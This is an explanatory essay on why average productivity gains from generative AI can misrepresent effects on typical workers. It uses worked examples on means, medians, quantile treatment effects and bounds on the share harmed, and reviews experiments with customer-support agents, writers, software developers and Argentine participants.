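# Why mean productivity gains from AI can mislead about effects on typical workers

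## What an average productivity gain measures

Productivity is the amount that people produce in an hour of work, not what they are paid for it. Economists have been measuring how generative AI, software that writes text and computer code on request, affects productivity since it spread into offices after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They usually report one average for everybody in the study. Probably the best-known result comes from Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and his co-authors, who found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of more than 5,000 customer-support agents by 15%. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, compares this average with the gain for the less skilled and less experienced agents in the same study, who solved around 30% more problems per hour. The average was therefore about half of what the novices gained,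 and the remaining agents must have gained less than 15% on average.

How far such an average can stand in for the experience of a typical worker depends first on what it is an average of.

### A task, an hour, an economy

Most experiments measure a single task, such as answering a customer or drafting a report. According to a review cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI usually raises productivity on a task by 20–60% in controlled studies and by 15–30% in most experiments in real workplaces. Some studies measure time saved and others measure output per hour, which give different percentages for the same change. A worker who cuts the time for a report from 60 minutes to 45 saves 25% of the time and produces 33% more reports per hour.

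But reports are only part of her work. If they take up a fifth of her week, spending 25% less time on them frees 5% of the week, or two hours out of forty. Her weekly productivity rises by about 5% if she fills those two hours with equally useful work, but doesn't change if she spends them at her desk without working.

*Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' methods handbook, defines labour productivity for a whole economy as real output (the quantity of goods and services, with price changes taken out) divided by hours worked. In the third quarter of 2026, this ratio was 2.4% higher than a year earlier for American businesses outside farming, according to revised figures in the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Better management and buying more machines or software can change the ratio, as can AI, so the bureau also publishes total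 factor productivity, which compares output with all the inputs, not just labour.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates the gain in national output by multiplying the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI cut costs by 20% on a tenth of all tasks, by value, the economy would gain roughly 2%. A large gain on some tasks can therefore produce only a small gain in national output.

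### The mean and the median

The mean is the total divided by the number of people, and the median is the value for the person in the middle when everyone is ranked from lowest to highest. The US Social Security Administration put mean US pay in 2023 at $63,933 and median pay at $43,223. The mean is much higher because a fairly small number of very high earners raise it without changing the median. The two can also grow at different rates. In 2020 the mean rose by 2.8% and the median by 1.1%, while in 2022 the mean rose by 5.3% and the median by 8.7%.

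The mean effect of AI, also called the average treatment effect, is the average difference that AI makes to some outcome across a whole group. It can be very different from the effect on most of the group. Suppose five workers each earn 50, and AI then raises one worker's pay to 100 while the other four still earn 50. Mean pay rises 20%, from 50 to 60, but median pay stays at 50 and no worker gets a 20% raise.

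### Three meanings of "the typical worker"

The definition of "typical worker" hardly matters in that example because four out of five people gained nothing. It matters more when workers start with different pay, as in this second version.

| Worker | Pay before AI | Pay after AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 60 | +30 |
| Ben | 40 | 45 | +5 |
| Carla | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Dev | 60 | 65 | +5 |
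| Eve | 70 | 75 | +5 |

Mean pay rises by 9. One way to find the effect on the typical worker is to pick the person who had median pay before AI came and follow her. That is Carla, and the effect is zero. Another way is to line up the five changes and take the middle one, which gives 5; this is the median of all individual effects. Or one can compare median pay before and after. It was 50 and is now 60, a change of 10, because Ana has jumped past Ben and Carla and now stands in the middle herself. (Economists call this last figure a quantile treatment effect, taken at the 50th percentile.)

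All three are reasonable interpretations of "what AI did for the typical worker", and they give 0, 5 and 10. A newspaper could correctly report a 20% rise in median pay even though Carla's pay hadn't risen.

### How researchers estimate an effect

The table shows the same people with and without AI in the same week, which nobody can observe for real workers. A randomized experiment instead compares two groups, with chance deciding who receives the tool. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half of the workers, picked at random, got a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into the email, document and meeting software they already used. Because the groups were random, any lasting difference between their averages should come from the licence or from chance, and chance tends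 to matter less as the groups get bigger. Over six months, the workers with a licence spent 1.3 hours a week less on email than they otherwise would have. Three of the paper's four authors work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and the firms had volunteered to be early adopters, so the result need not hold for workplaces in general.

Such an experiment measures the mean of the individual effects. Deaton and Cartwright explain in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* that this is possible because the difference between two averages equals the average of the individual differences, even though no one can see any of those differences. The difference between two medians does not generally equal the median individual difference. Suppose researchers ran an experiment on thousands of workers like the five in the table. They would find median pay of 50 in the group without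 AI and 60 in the group with it, a difference of 10. If they had recorded everyone's pay beforehand, they could also compare people who started near the middle and estimate the average effect for workers like Carla. They could not find the median individual change of 5 without further assumptions, because each person appears in only one group and researchers therefore cannot observe anyone's individual change.

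Often access to AI isn't random, because employers have bought it where they thought it would be useful. Researchers then tend to rely on exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is being used for. Exposure is estimated for whole occupations, so a translator in a highly exposed one may never open the software. Researchers also can't tell from a high score whether AI will help the translator or replace her. Exposure does track use fairly well. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, a survey of 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea, Suh and Oh (2026) found that workers in more exposed occupations used generative AI more and saved more time with it.

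A difference-in-differences study compares changes over time between firms with more and less work exposed to AI. If output per hour rises from 100 to 108 in highly exposed firms and from 100 to 105 in firms with little exposure, the method treats the rise of 5 as what would have happened anyway and attributes the other 3 to AI. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) applies this idea to firms that differed, before November 2022, in the share of payroll going to occupations whose work generative AI can do. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. That assumption fails if the exposed firms were already improving faster, or if something else affected them at the same time, such as the shift in demand for digital services after the pandemic. Researchers can check for an earlier divergence by looking at the years before AI arrived, but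 another change that coincided with AI's arrival is harder to rule out. The estimate of 3 is again an average over all the exposed firms and everyone in them.

### From a faster task to a household's income

Even if the average productivity gain is accurate, it improves a worker's standard of living only if several things happen in turn: the task gets faster, the worker has hours freed up, those hours are used to produce more, the extra output leads to higher pay, the worker keeps the job or finds another, and the household ends up with more income. At any of these steps, the gain can stop or go to someone else.

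In the Copilot experiment, regular users, meaning those who used the tool in at least half of the weeks, cut their email time by 3.6 hours a week, or 31%. People used Copilot most in video meetings, but meetings took as long as before. Dillon and colleagues suspect this is because a shorter meeting needs everybody's agreement, while anyone can change how they handle their own inbox. Regular users also gained nearly four hours a week of uninterrupted time, but the number of documents they completed did not measurably change. They may have done better work or other work, but this can't be determined from the software logs.

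Suh and Oh asked workers about output directly. People who had used generative AI in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by 3.8% on average, but the time saved had almost no correlation with change in output (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the gain as leisure on the job. This conclusion calls for some caution because workers were estimating both quantities, and errors in such estimates push a correlation towards zero. If they are right, though, official productivity statistics miss the benefit to these workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts coffee breaks as hours worked, so a worker who does the same job with more breaks is better off but has the same measured productivity as before.

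If output rises, the employer has more to sell and can use the gain to raise wages, increase profits or lower prices. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, employment or wages can rise if customers want at least as much extra output as AI makes possible, but otherwise a firm can make what it made before with fewer people. Job loss also distorts averages. If a firm dismisses its lowest-paid staff, mean pay rises without anyone getting a raise, because the people who left are no longer in the data.

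A household's income may also include a second earner's pay or income from shares. Leigh argues that AI could narrow the gaps in workers' pay and still widen the gaps in total income, because when a machine takes over a task, part of the income from that task moves from the worker to the machine's owner.

### What the dispute is about

The mean, rather than the median, is the right statistic for total output, because the total is the mean times the number of people. A company deciding whether to buy 5,000 licences needs to know the average gain per licence, and for that decision it can ignore how the gain is spread. Acemoglu likewise needs only the average saving on the affected tasks to estimate what AI adds to national output.

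People disagree about using the average to judge how workers are doing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes productivity statistics as useful for tracking changes in the standard of living, with good reason. Unless output per hour grows, one group's pay can rise for long only at the expense of another's, or through longer hours. Tholen and Westwood (2026), in *Can the fourth industrial revolution solve the productivity problem?*, reply that the concept of productivity leaves out a prior question, "who captures the gains from increased output". They add that the studies finding gains from AI mostly look at tasks or firms over short periods and don't examine whether wages improve. Their article is conceptual, with no new data, and doesn't establish that workers will miss out. But they are largely right about what the studies measure, and their position is compatible with the Bureau's.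 The extra 50 in the first example is enough to pay all five workers 60, but it could also all go to one of them, and the productivity gain would be 20% in either case.

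## How a mean effect can differ from what most people experience

Statisticians define AI's effect on a worker as the difference between her outcome with the tool and her outcome without it, which they call her potential outcomes. If she would solve 32 problems a day with AI and 30 without it, the effect is 2. But once her employer gives her the tool, nobody can observe how many she would have solved without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference".

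Sometimes a reasonable assumption can fill in the outcome we can't observe. In Holland's example, someone who flicks a light switch and sees the light come on can be fairly sure that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. A worker's output is less predictable. She may have solved 30 problems a day without AI last month, but she now has more practice and perhaps easier customers, so that number is only a rough guide to what she would do without AI today.

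The other way out is to estimate an average instead of the effect on one person. Write Y(1) for a person's outcome with AI, Y(0) for the outcome without it, and E for the average over everybody. Then

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

Each term on the right requires only one outcome per person, so comparing two randomly assigned groups, as in the Copilot experiment, estimates the mean effect but doesn't show the individual effects behind it.

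Suppose that a third of workers solve 10 problems a day without AI, a third solve 20 and a third solve 30. In the group with AI, the figures are 12, 22 and 32. Here are two ways that could have happened.

| Without AI | With AI, if everyone gains | With AI, if most people lose |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 (+2) | 32 (+22) |
| 20 | 22 (+2) | 12 (−8) |
| 30 | 32 (+2) | 22 (−8) |

The mean effect is 2 in both cases, and the experiment produces the same data, so recruiting more workers wouldn't help to tell the cases apart. *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments* (Clements, Heckman and Smith, 1994) showed that even under ideal conditions an experiment generally determines the mean effect but not the median effect or the distribution of effects. One exception is a programme that affects everyone equally. According to *Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Smith, 2022), most of the literature assumed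 equal effects until about twenty years earlier, usually without saying so.

### Comparing one percentile at a time

An experiment does show the whole spread of outcomes in each group, so researchers can compare more than two averages. The quantile treatment effect at percentile q is

QTE(q) = Q₁(q) − Q₀(q),

where Q₁(q) is the smallest value that at least a share q of people do not exceed with AI, and Q₀(q) is the same thing without AI. At q = 0.5 this is the difference between the two medians, and at q = 0.1 it compares the 10th percentiles.

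In the earlier example of Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev and Eve, pay from lowest to highest was 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 before AI, and 45, 50, 60, 65 and 75 afterwards. The differences at each rank are 15, 10, 10, 5 and 5. Their average is 9, the same as the mean effect, and the average difference over all percentiles always equals the mean effect. But nobody gained 15 or 10, and Ana, who started with the lowest pay, gained 30.

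The differences would have matched what happened to each person if everyone had kept their place in the ranking. Economists call this condition rank invariance, and it failed here because Ana overtook Ben and Carla. When it fails, quantile treatment effects make the changes look more even than they were. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Networks, Panels, and other Outcome Matrices* (2022) shows that, in general, the average squared quantile difference is never larger than the average squared individual effect. In an extreme case, AI causes a worker earning 40 and a worker earning 80 to swap pay. The mean effect and every quantile treatment effect are zero, even though one worker has lost half their pay.

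Rank invariance, the assumption that people keep the same rank with or without a programme, may be a decent approximation in some cases. Clements and colleagues examined the earnings of adult women in a job-training experiment, and got plausible distributions of effects only when they assumed that women's earnings with the programme were strongly related to what they would earn without it. A weaker assumption, rank similarity, allows people's ranks to change at random but not systematically. *Instrumental Variable Quantile Regression* (2020) treats it as reasonable in many contexts but not innocuous. In a study of 401(k) plans, which are American retirement accounts, it could fail because some employers match their workers' contributions.

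With AI there is more reason to expect workers' rankings to change, since software can do the part of a job that used to set the best workers apart. In a board-game experiment, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players with an AI assistant finished with 27.3 of the 64 discs on average, against 21.5 for players without one. Among 97 assisted players, those who did better with AI tended to do worse in the rounds they played without it (a correlation of −0.31). Relying on the assistant may have kept some players from learning the game, so this isn't quite a comparison of potential outcomes. Still, the negative correlation would be surprising if the same people did best with and without AI.

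Even without rank invariance, a negative quantile treatment effect proves that somebody lost. Suppose the 20th percentile of weekly pay is 400 without AI and 350 with it. At least 20% of people then earn 350 or less with AI, but fewer than 20% would earn that little without it, so some people must earn less with AI than they would without it. Positive effects at every quantile don't prove that nobody lost. In the table of problems solved, every quantile treatment effect is +2 even when two thirds of the workers lose.

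### What the average left out in Connecticut

The best-known demonstration comes from welfare reform. In 1996 and early 1997, the research organisation MDRC randomly assigned 4,803 welfare cases in Connecticut either to the existing programme or to a new one called Jobs First. Under the existing programme, a woman's benefits shrank as her earnings grew. Jobs First let her keep her full benefits as long as she earned less than the poverty line, but normally stopped her benefits after 21 months.

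*What Mean Impacts Miss* (Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes, 2006) started from economic theory's predictions about such welfare rules. Some women would not work under either programme. Others would start working, or work more, because they no longer lost benefits by doing so. Some women earning a little above the poverty line would cut their hours to qualify. An average would combine these increases and reductions in work.

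In the first seven quarters, before anyone had reached the time limit, mean earnings were $82 a quarter higher under Jobs First, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The quantile treatment effects ranged from −$300 to +$500. As the theory predicted, they were zero across almost the whole bottom half (where neither group had earnings), positive in the middle and negative near the top. The evidence for the negative effects was only marginal, though.

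Once the time limit had begun to apply, mean income from earnings, cash welfare and food stamps was just $14 a quarter higher under Jobs First than in the control group, where it was about $2,700. The means were close because losses in one part of the income distribution largely offset gains in another. There was no difference in the lowest 18 percentiles, but in the next 24, income was lower under Jobs First by as much as $300. Gains of up to $300 appeared mostly in the upper half. If the reform had had no effect, a loss as large as the biggest one would have occurred by chance about 2% of the time.

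Bitler and colleagues could show that some women lost, but not which ones. Women may have changed rank. Each woman is also counted once per quarter, so she can be at the 30th percentile in spring and the 60th in autumn. Rank changes would not necessarily make the result less worrying. Bitler and colleagues point out that if these changes kept the number of losers small, each loser must have lost a particularly large amount.

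Most researchers look for uneven effects more simply, by comparing subgroup averages. In Jobs First, comparing high-school dropouts with other women would have missed nearly all the unevenness, because the two groups' mean effects barely differed. Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes (2014), in *Can Variation in Subgroups' Average Treatment Effects Explain Treatment Effect Heterogeneity?*, tested the approach more thoroughly. For each woman in the control group, they added her subgroup's average effect to her earnings, then checked whether the resulting spread of earnings resembled the real one under Jobs First. It mostly didn't, and even their most flexible version failed to reproduce the losses near the top.

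Some subgroups did much better than others, however. When Bitler and colleagues divided the women by their earnings seven quarters before the experiment, the mean effect was +$157 for those who had earned nothing, +$35 for low earners and −$361 for high earners. Standard surveys usually lack such earnings histories. The same problem could easily arise with AI. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), people taught themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. The model raised average performance, but some people gained little or did worse. Skill at getting answers out of the model, filtering them and checking them predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Few employers record that skill.

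### Putting limits on the fraction harmed

Some outcomes have only two values, such as meeting or missing a sales target. Suppose that 60% of workers meet the target without AI and 70% meet it with AI. There are four kinds of worker: those who meet it either way, those who miss it either way, those who meet it only with AI, and those who are harmed by AI because they meet it only without AI.

The workers harmed by AI are those who would meet the target without it but miss it with AI. Without AI, 60% of workers would meet the target, but only 30% miss it with AI, so at most 30% can be harmed. The fraction harmed is therefore between 0% and 30%, and the table shows that both extremes are possible.

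| Kind of worker | If AI harms nobody | If AI harms as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the target either way | 60% | 30% |
| Meets it only with AI | 10% | 40% |
| Meets it only without AI | 0% | 30% |
| Misses it either way | 30% | 0% |

In general, if p₀ is the success rate without AI and p₁ the rate with it,

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ fraction harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

These limits go back to work by Gadbury and colleagues in 2004, according to *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025).

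Knowing more about the workers can narrow the range for the share harmed. Suppose half are experienced and half are new. The success rate drops from 80% to 60% among the experienced workers and rises from 40% to 80% among the new ones, so the overall rates are still 60% and 70%. But AI must have harmed at least 20% of the experienced workers, because their success rate fell by 20 percentage points. Since they are half of the workforce, the lower limit for the whole workforce is now 10%. The upper limit stays at 30%, the average of the two groups' upper limits of 40% for experienced workers and 20% for new ones. A milder version of this may happen in practice. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, warns that average gains can mask declines in quality among top performers.

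Kallus (2022) proved the general version in *What's the Harm?*. Calculating the two limits separately for people with each combination of recorded characteristics, then averaging them over the population, gives the narrowest range the data can support. Every value inside that range fits the data equally well. Recording more characteristics can narrow the range but never widen it. The range shrinks to a single number only if, for practically every combination, the outcome is certain either with the treatment or without it. That would be the case if every worker met the target with AI, because AI could not then have harmed anyone.

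Kallus estimated a lower limit on the fraction of people harmed by a hypothetical switch from private to public job counselling, using an experiment in France in which some unemployed people got counselling from a public agency and others from private firms. The switch had a slightly positive mean effect on finding work within six months. The lower limit on the fraction harmed was zero without background information on the job seekers, but above zero with it, even after allowing for sampling error. The switch would therefore have kept some people from finding work in that time, although nobody can say exactly whom.

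Researchers can get an exact figure by assuming more, but it is only as reliable as the added assumptions. *The Promises of Multiple Experiments* (2025) combines several experiments, while *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study* (2025) uses a characteristic measured at the start of a single experiment.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, question the usefulness of the fraction harmed. They object to defining harm by a person's outcomes with and without treatment, because nobody can observe both. They prove that, for a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the lower limit on the fraction harmed rises above zero only when the treatment makes some identifiable group worse off on average. An analyst comparing group averages would find the same harm. In the two-group example, the whole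 10% comes from the experienced workers, so this comparison would find it.

They are right about detecting harm, but the upper limit shows that AI may have harmed up to 20% of the new workers, even though their success rate doubled. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) explains that even a subgroup's mean effect is a difference between two averages, so it doesn't count how many people in the subgroup were worse off.

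### Why the median is no cure

In the example in which one worker's pay doubled and nobody else's changed, reporting the median alongside the mean would have shown that the typical worker's pay hadn't changed. Reporting both is a good habit, but the median can hide a large loss just as easily as the mean can.

Suppose five workers each earn 50, and after AI arrives they earn 90, 55, 55, 50 and 20. Mean pay rises by 8%, from 50 to 54. Median pay rises by 10%, from 50 to 55, and the median individual change is a gain of 5. Yet one worker has lost 60% of her pay. Median pay would still be up 10% if she and the worker who stayed on 50 had both lost all their pay, because the median depends only on the middle worker's pay, not on how much those below earn.

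An experiment on thousands of such workers could find this loss by looking at the lower end of the pay distribution. Yan and colleagues give limits on the fraction harmed for outcomes like pay that can take many values. Their method compares the share of workers below each level of pay with AI and without it. The largest amount by which the share with AI exceeds the share without it is the smallest fraction of workers AI could have harmed. Here 20% of workers earn less than 50 with AI and nobody does without it, so AI must have harmed at least 20%. The loss would also appear at the 10th percentile, where pay falls from 50 to 20.

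Individual losses are this easy to see in the pay distribution only because everyone started on the same pay. In a real workforce, a low-paid worker can rise to the pay level that another worker has fallen from, which hides the loss. The 10th percentile also wouldn't have moved if one worker in a hundred, rather than one in five, had lost 60%. Even an inequality-weighted average, which gives more weight to a dollar that goes to someone poorer, lets other people's gains offset one person's loss.

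### The danger of searching for losers

If overall figures can miss the people who lose, researchers will want to look for them by grouping workers by characteristics such as age, occupation and experience. But anyone who tests enough groups will probably find apparent losers even when there are none. Suppose AI has no effect on anybody and a researcher tests 20 separate groups, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

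The lower limit on the fraction harmed is especially sensitive to chance because it adds up the groups that did worse and counts the others as zero. With many small groups, about half will look slightly worse by luck, and a calculation that doesn't account for this will count those chance differences as harm.

One remedy is to choose a few groups in advance, with a reason for each. Smith recommends working out who is likely to respond differently before collecting the data, so that researchers record the relevant characteristics. In studies of AI, earlier performance is a good candidate, because a Kenyan experiment found that AI advice helped stronger small businesses and hurt weaker ones. The Jobs First findings are fairly convincing for a similar reason. Bitler and colleagues predicted the pattern from the programme's rules, then tested ranges of percentiles jointly rather than picking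 out the worst one.

Researchers can also demand stronger evidence when they run more tests. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 groups each result needs a p-value below 0.25%. Researchers should also test whether the groups differ from each other, not just whether any one group shows a significant effect. The mean effects in Jobs First were $105 for high-school dropouts and $42 for high-school graduates, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance 47% of the time. The differences by earnings history were statistically significant.

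A fourth method is to look for people who do worse in one part of the data and measure the effect in another. Kallus, for example, divides the sample into five parts, uses four to predict which people do worse with the treatment, and uses the fifth to check how people with that prediction did. This is repeated until each part has been used for the check. If a group did worse only by chance in the first four parts, there is no reason to expect it to do worse in the fifth. Poor predictions tend to make the estimated lower limit too low rather than too high, so a positive result remains credible.

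All of these precautions make real losses harder to find. If an experiment divides 1,000 workers into 20 equal groups, each group has about 25 people with AI and 25 without it. At a significance threshold of 0.25%, the experiment would miss all but very large effects, so finding no losers would be weak evidence that there weren't any.

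## Experiments in which weaker workers gain most

Studies of which workers benefit most from AI usually compare people of different skill, measured by earlier performance or experience. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten such studies. AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker workers in seven and widened it in three. The seven, which include the customer-support study with the 15% average, are the main reason to think that an average can understate how much AI helps weaker workers.

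### New agents and weak writers

Most of the 5,172 agents in the customer-support study, by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, worked in the Philippines and helped American clients of a large software company. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025), the company gave an AI assistant to some agents before others in 2020 and 2021. The economists could compare agents who had the assistant with similar agents who didn't have it yet, although the order wasn't random.

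The assistant used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, with extra training on conversations by the company's best agents. It suggested replies that agents could use or ignore while talking to customers. This in effect gave new agents some of the best agents' know-how. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with six months' experience who didn't. Agents also seem to have learned from it, because those who had improved with the assistant still did better when it was unavailable.

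The best agents had less to learn from suggestions modelled on their own conversations. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect on the most experienced agents as small, compared with a gain of around 30% for novices. The economist Guy Lichtinger writes in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that the most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. It therefore isn't clear that the assistant helped them overall.

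In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang ran a writing experiment in January and February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. They asked 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, consultants and managers, to each write two short pieces, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the two pieces, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. People from the same occupations graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI.

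ChatGPT cut the average time by 40% and raised average quality by 18%. People with a low grade on their first piece of writing gained one to two points on the second and saved about ten minutes. People with a high first grade saved about as much time, but their grades stayed the same. First grades also predicted second grades less well with ChatGPT (a correlation of 0.14) than without it (0.41).

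The weaker writers had not necessarily learned to write better. A third of the people offered ChatGPT reported handing in its first answer unchanged, and most of those who edited it spent very little time doing so. People who used ChatGPT got no higher grades than its raw output did. When nearly everyone submits text written by the same software, differences in writing skill can hardly affect the grades. Noy and Zhang point out that the tasks also suited ChatGPT, because they required clear, fairly generic writing and no knowledge of a particular company.

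### Software developers doing their usual work

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined experiments on developers doing their real jobs at three companies. Each company gave randomly chosen developers early access to GitHub Copilot, a coding tool separate from the Copilot office assistant. The version from 2022 and 2023 mainly suggested the next piece of code as a developer typed. Two of the six authors work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

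The main outcome was the number of pull requests a developer completed each week. A pull request is a batch of code that a developer submits for colleagues to review. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the standard errors.

| Company | Developers | Experiment | Change in pull requests | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | Sept 2022–Apr 2023 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
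| Accenture | 316 | July–Dec 2023 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | 3,030 | Sept–Oct 2023 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| All three | 4,867 | | +26% | +6% to +46% |

The combined estimate of 26% is therefore good evidence of a gain but poor evidence of its size. It applies to developers who took up Copilot because the company offered it, and many who were offered it didn't sign up. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited did.

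Only the Microsoft data include how long people had worked at the company. Developers with less than the median time there raised their output by 27–39%, depending on the measure, against 8–13% for the others. But differences this large would arise by chance more than a fifth of the time even if Copilot helped both groups equally. A simpler comparison of everyone Microsoft invited with everyone it didn't shows a much clearer advantage for newer staff. Newer staff were more likely to adopt Copilot, so some of that advantage may come from using it more rather than gaining more from its use. Studies often cite this experiment as showing that AI helps less experienced developers most, but it is weaker evidence for that than for the average gain.

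### People with and without higher education

A firm hires fairly similar people for the same job, so a study inside one firm can't reveal much about people it would never have hired. Cruces and colleagues therefore recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, through survey companies. 520 had finished high school but completed less than half of any further degree, and the other 654 had more education. Between September and November 2025, each participant answered an email from a fictional boss about a business in trouble, such as a cafeteria. They had to work out the cause of the trouble from a short report with a figure and a table, then propose a solution. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant running GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

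The results are in standard deviations, a measure of spread, based on the scores of less educated people without AI. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. AI raised the less educated group's score by 1.242 and the more educated group's by 0.834, which reduced the gap by about three quarters, to 0.139. Less educated people with AI scored far higher than more educated people without it.

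Everybody then answered questions about the same case without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.171 higher than less educated people who hadn't, so they had retained something. But they scored 0.200 lower than more educated people who had also used it. The assistant had improved the work people submitted with its help much more than their performance without it.

How people used the AI seems to have mattered. Among those who asked it for help with most of the task, people who worked quickly and people who took longer scored almost the same on the task, but the slower workers scored about two thirds of a standard deviation higher on the later questions. Nobody had assigned people to work slowly, so the slower workers may also have differed in interest or ability.

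### When the average understates the gain at the bottom

Suppose that a company has five equally large groups of workers, from least to most skilled, and that AI helps the least skilled most.

| Skill group | Output before AI | Gain | Output with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.0 | 35% | 1.35 |
| Second | 1.5 | 20% | 1.80 |
| Middle | 2.0 | 12% | 2.24 |
| Fourth | 2.5 | 6% | 2.65 |
| Highest | 3.0 | 2% | 3.06 |
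| Total | 10.0 | | 11.10 |

The mean of the five gains is 15%, less than half of what the lowest group gains, so a reader who sees only the mean will underestimate the effect on the weakest workers. The mean is also more than the middle group gains, and far more than the top two groups gain. The best workers produced three times as much as the weakest before AI, and about 2.3 times as much afterwards.

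Total output rises by only 11%, because the workers with the largest percentage gains produce the least. The lowest group's 35% gain adds 0.35 units, and the highest group's 2% gain adds 0.06. If the gains were reversed, with 2% at the bottom and 35% at the top, the mean would still be 15% and the middle group would still gain 12%, but total output would rise by 19%. Growth in total output can therefore be well above or below the mean of the workers' percentage gains.

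### Why a gap can shrink and then grow

GPT-3, GPT-3.5, the early Copilot and GPT-4.1 are all well behind the models available at the end of 2026, so the percentages from these experiments are out of date. Benzell and Myers give a reason why the pattern of weaker workers gaining most might not last either.

In their model, a job consists of several tasks and each worker has a certain skill at each one. For example, a job might have two tasks, drafting and judgement, with output equal to the square root of the product of the worker's two skills. The weaker worker has a skill of 4 at both and produces √(4 × 4) = 4. The stronger worker has 9 at both and produces 9. The company then buys a tool that can draft but can't judge, and each worker uses it only if it drafts better than they do.

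| Tool's drafting skill | Weaker worker's output | Stronger worker's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 16 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 36 | 12 | 18 | 6 |

A tool that drafts as well as the stronger worker helps only the weaker one, whose output rises to √(9 × 4) = 6, so the gap shrinks from 5 to 3. Once the tool drafts better than both of them, both hand over their drafting and differ only in judgement. Further improvements in drafting then help the worker with better judgement more, and by the time the tool reaches 36, the gap is larger than it was before AI. In the 2026 version of the paper, Benzell and Myers report that the gap shrinks and later grows in many of the cases they study.

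The rise depends partly on how one measures inequality. Benzell and Myers use the difference in output. The ratio of outputs in this example falls from 2.25 to 1.5 and stays there however good the tool gets. But the ratio would also rise again if good drafting compensated less for poor judgement than it does in this formula.

So far the stronger worker has been better at both tasks, which economists call positively correlated skills. Suppose instead that the stronger worker has a drafting skill of 4 and a judgement skill of 16, and so produces 8, while the weaker worker has 9 and 4 and produces 6. A tool with a drafting skill of 9 does not help the weaker worker, who already drafts at that level, but it raises the stronger worker's output to √(9 × 16) = 12. The tool therefore widens the gap from 2 to 6, although it narrowed the gap between the first pair of workers.

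A tool with a skill of 9 at judgement would instead raise the weaker worker's output to 9, above the stronger worker's 8. The gap would be 1 rather than 2, but the weaker worker would now be ahead.

Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between the mathematical and verbal scores of 1,618 Americans on the SAT, a college admissions test. The correlation was positive in every industry and occupation they examined. If workers who are good at one skill are usually good at others, and the AI tools in the experiments were better than the weaker workers but not better than the best ones, the model predicts the narrower gap between workers that most studies found.

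That is a plausible explanation, but test scores in two school subjects are a rough measure of skill at job tasks. The correlation can also be negative inside a firm even if positive in the population. A firm that employs only people who produce about 8 will have some good drafters with poor judgement and some poor drafters with good judgement, because people who are good at both can get a better job elsewhere. The explanation therefore seems more convincing for the broad sample in Argentina than for support agents at one company.

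The model also assumes that people know when the tool is better than they are, but Benzell and Myers acknowledge that some experiments have found workers doing worse with AI. In the model, the gap disappears permanently in one case, when AI outperforms everyone at every task, because workers' skills then no longer affect output.

### From smaller performance gaps to lower inequality

Lichtinger accepts that AI narrowed the gaps in these experiments but doubts that we can infer much about inequality from this. His first objection is that people on different pay mostly do different work. Suppose a junior analyst earns 60, a senior analyst 100 and a cleaner 30, and that pay follows output. AI raises the junior analyst's pay to 80 and the senior's to 110, but leaves the cleaner's at 30. The gap between the analysts shrinks from 40 to 30, which is all an experiment on analysts would measure. But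 the gap between the junior analyst and the cleaner grows from 30 to 50.

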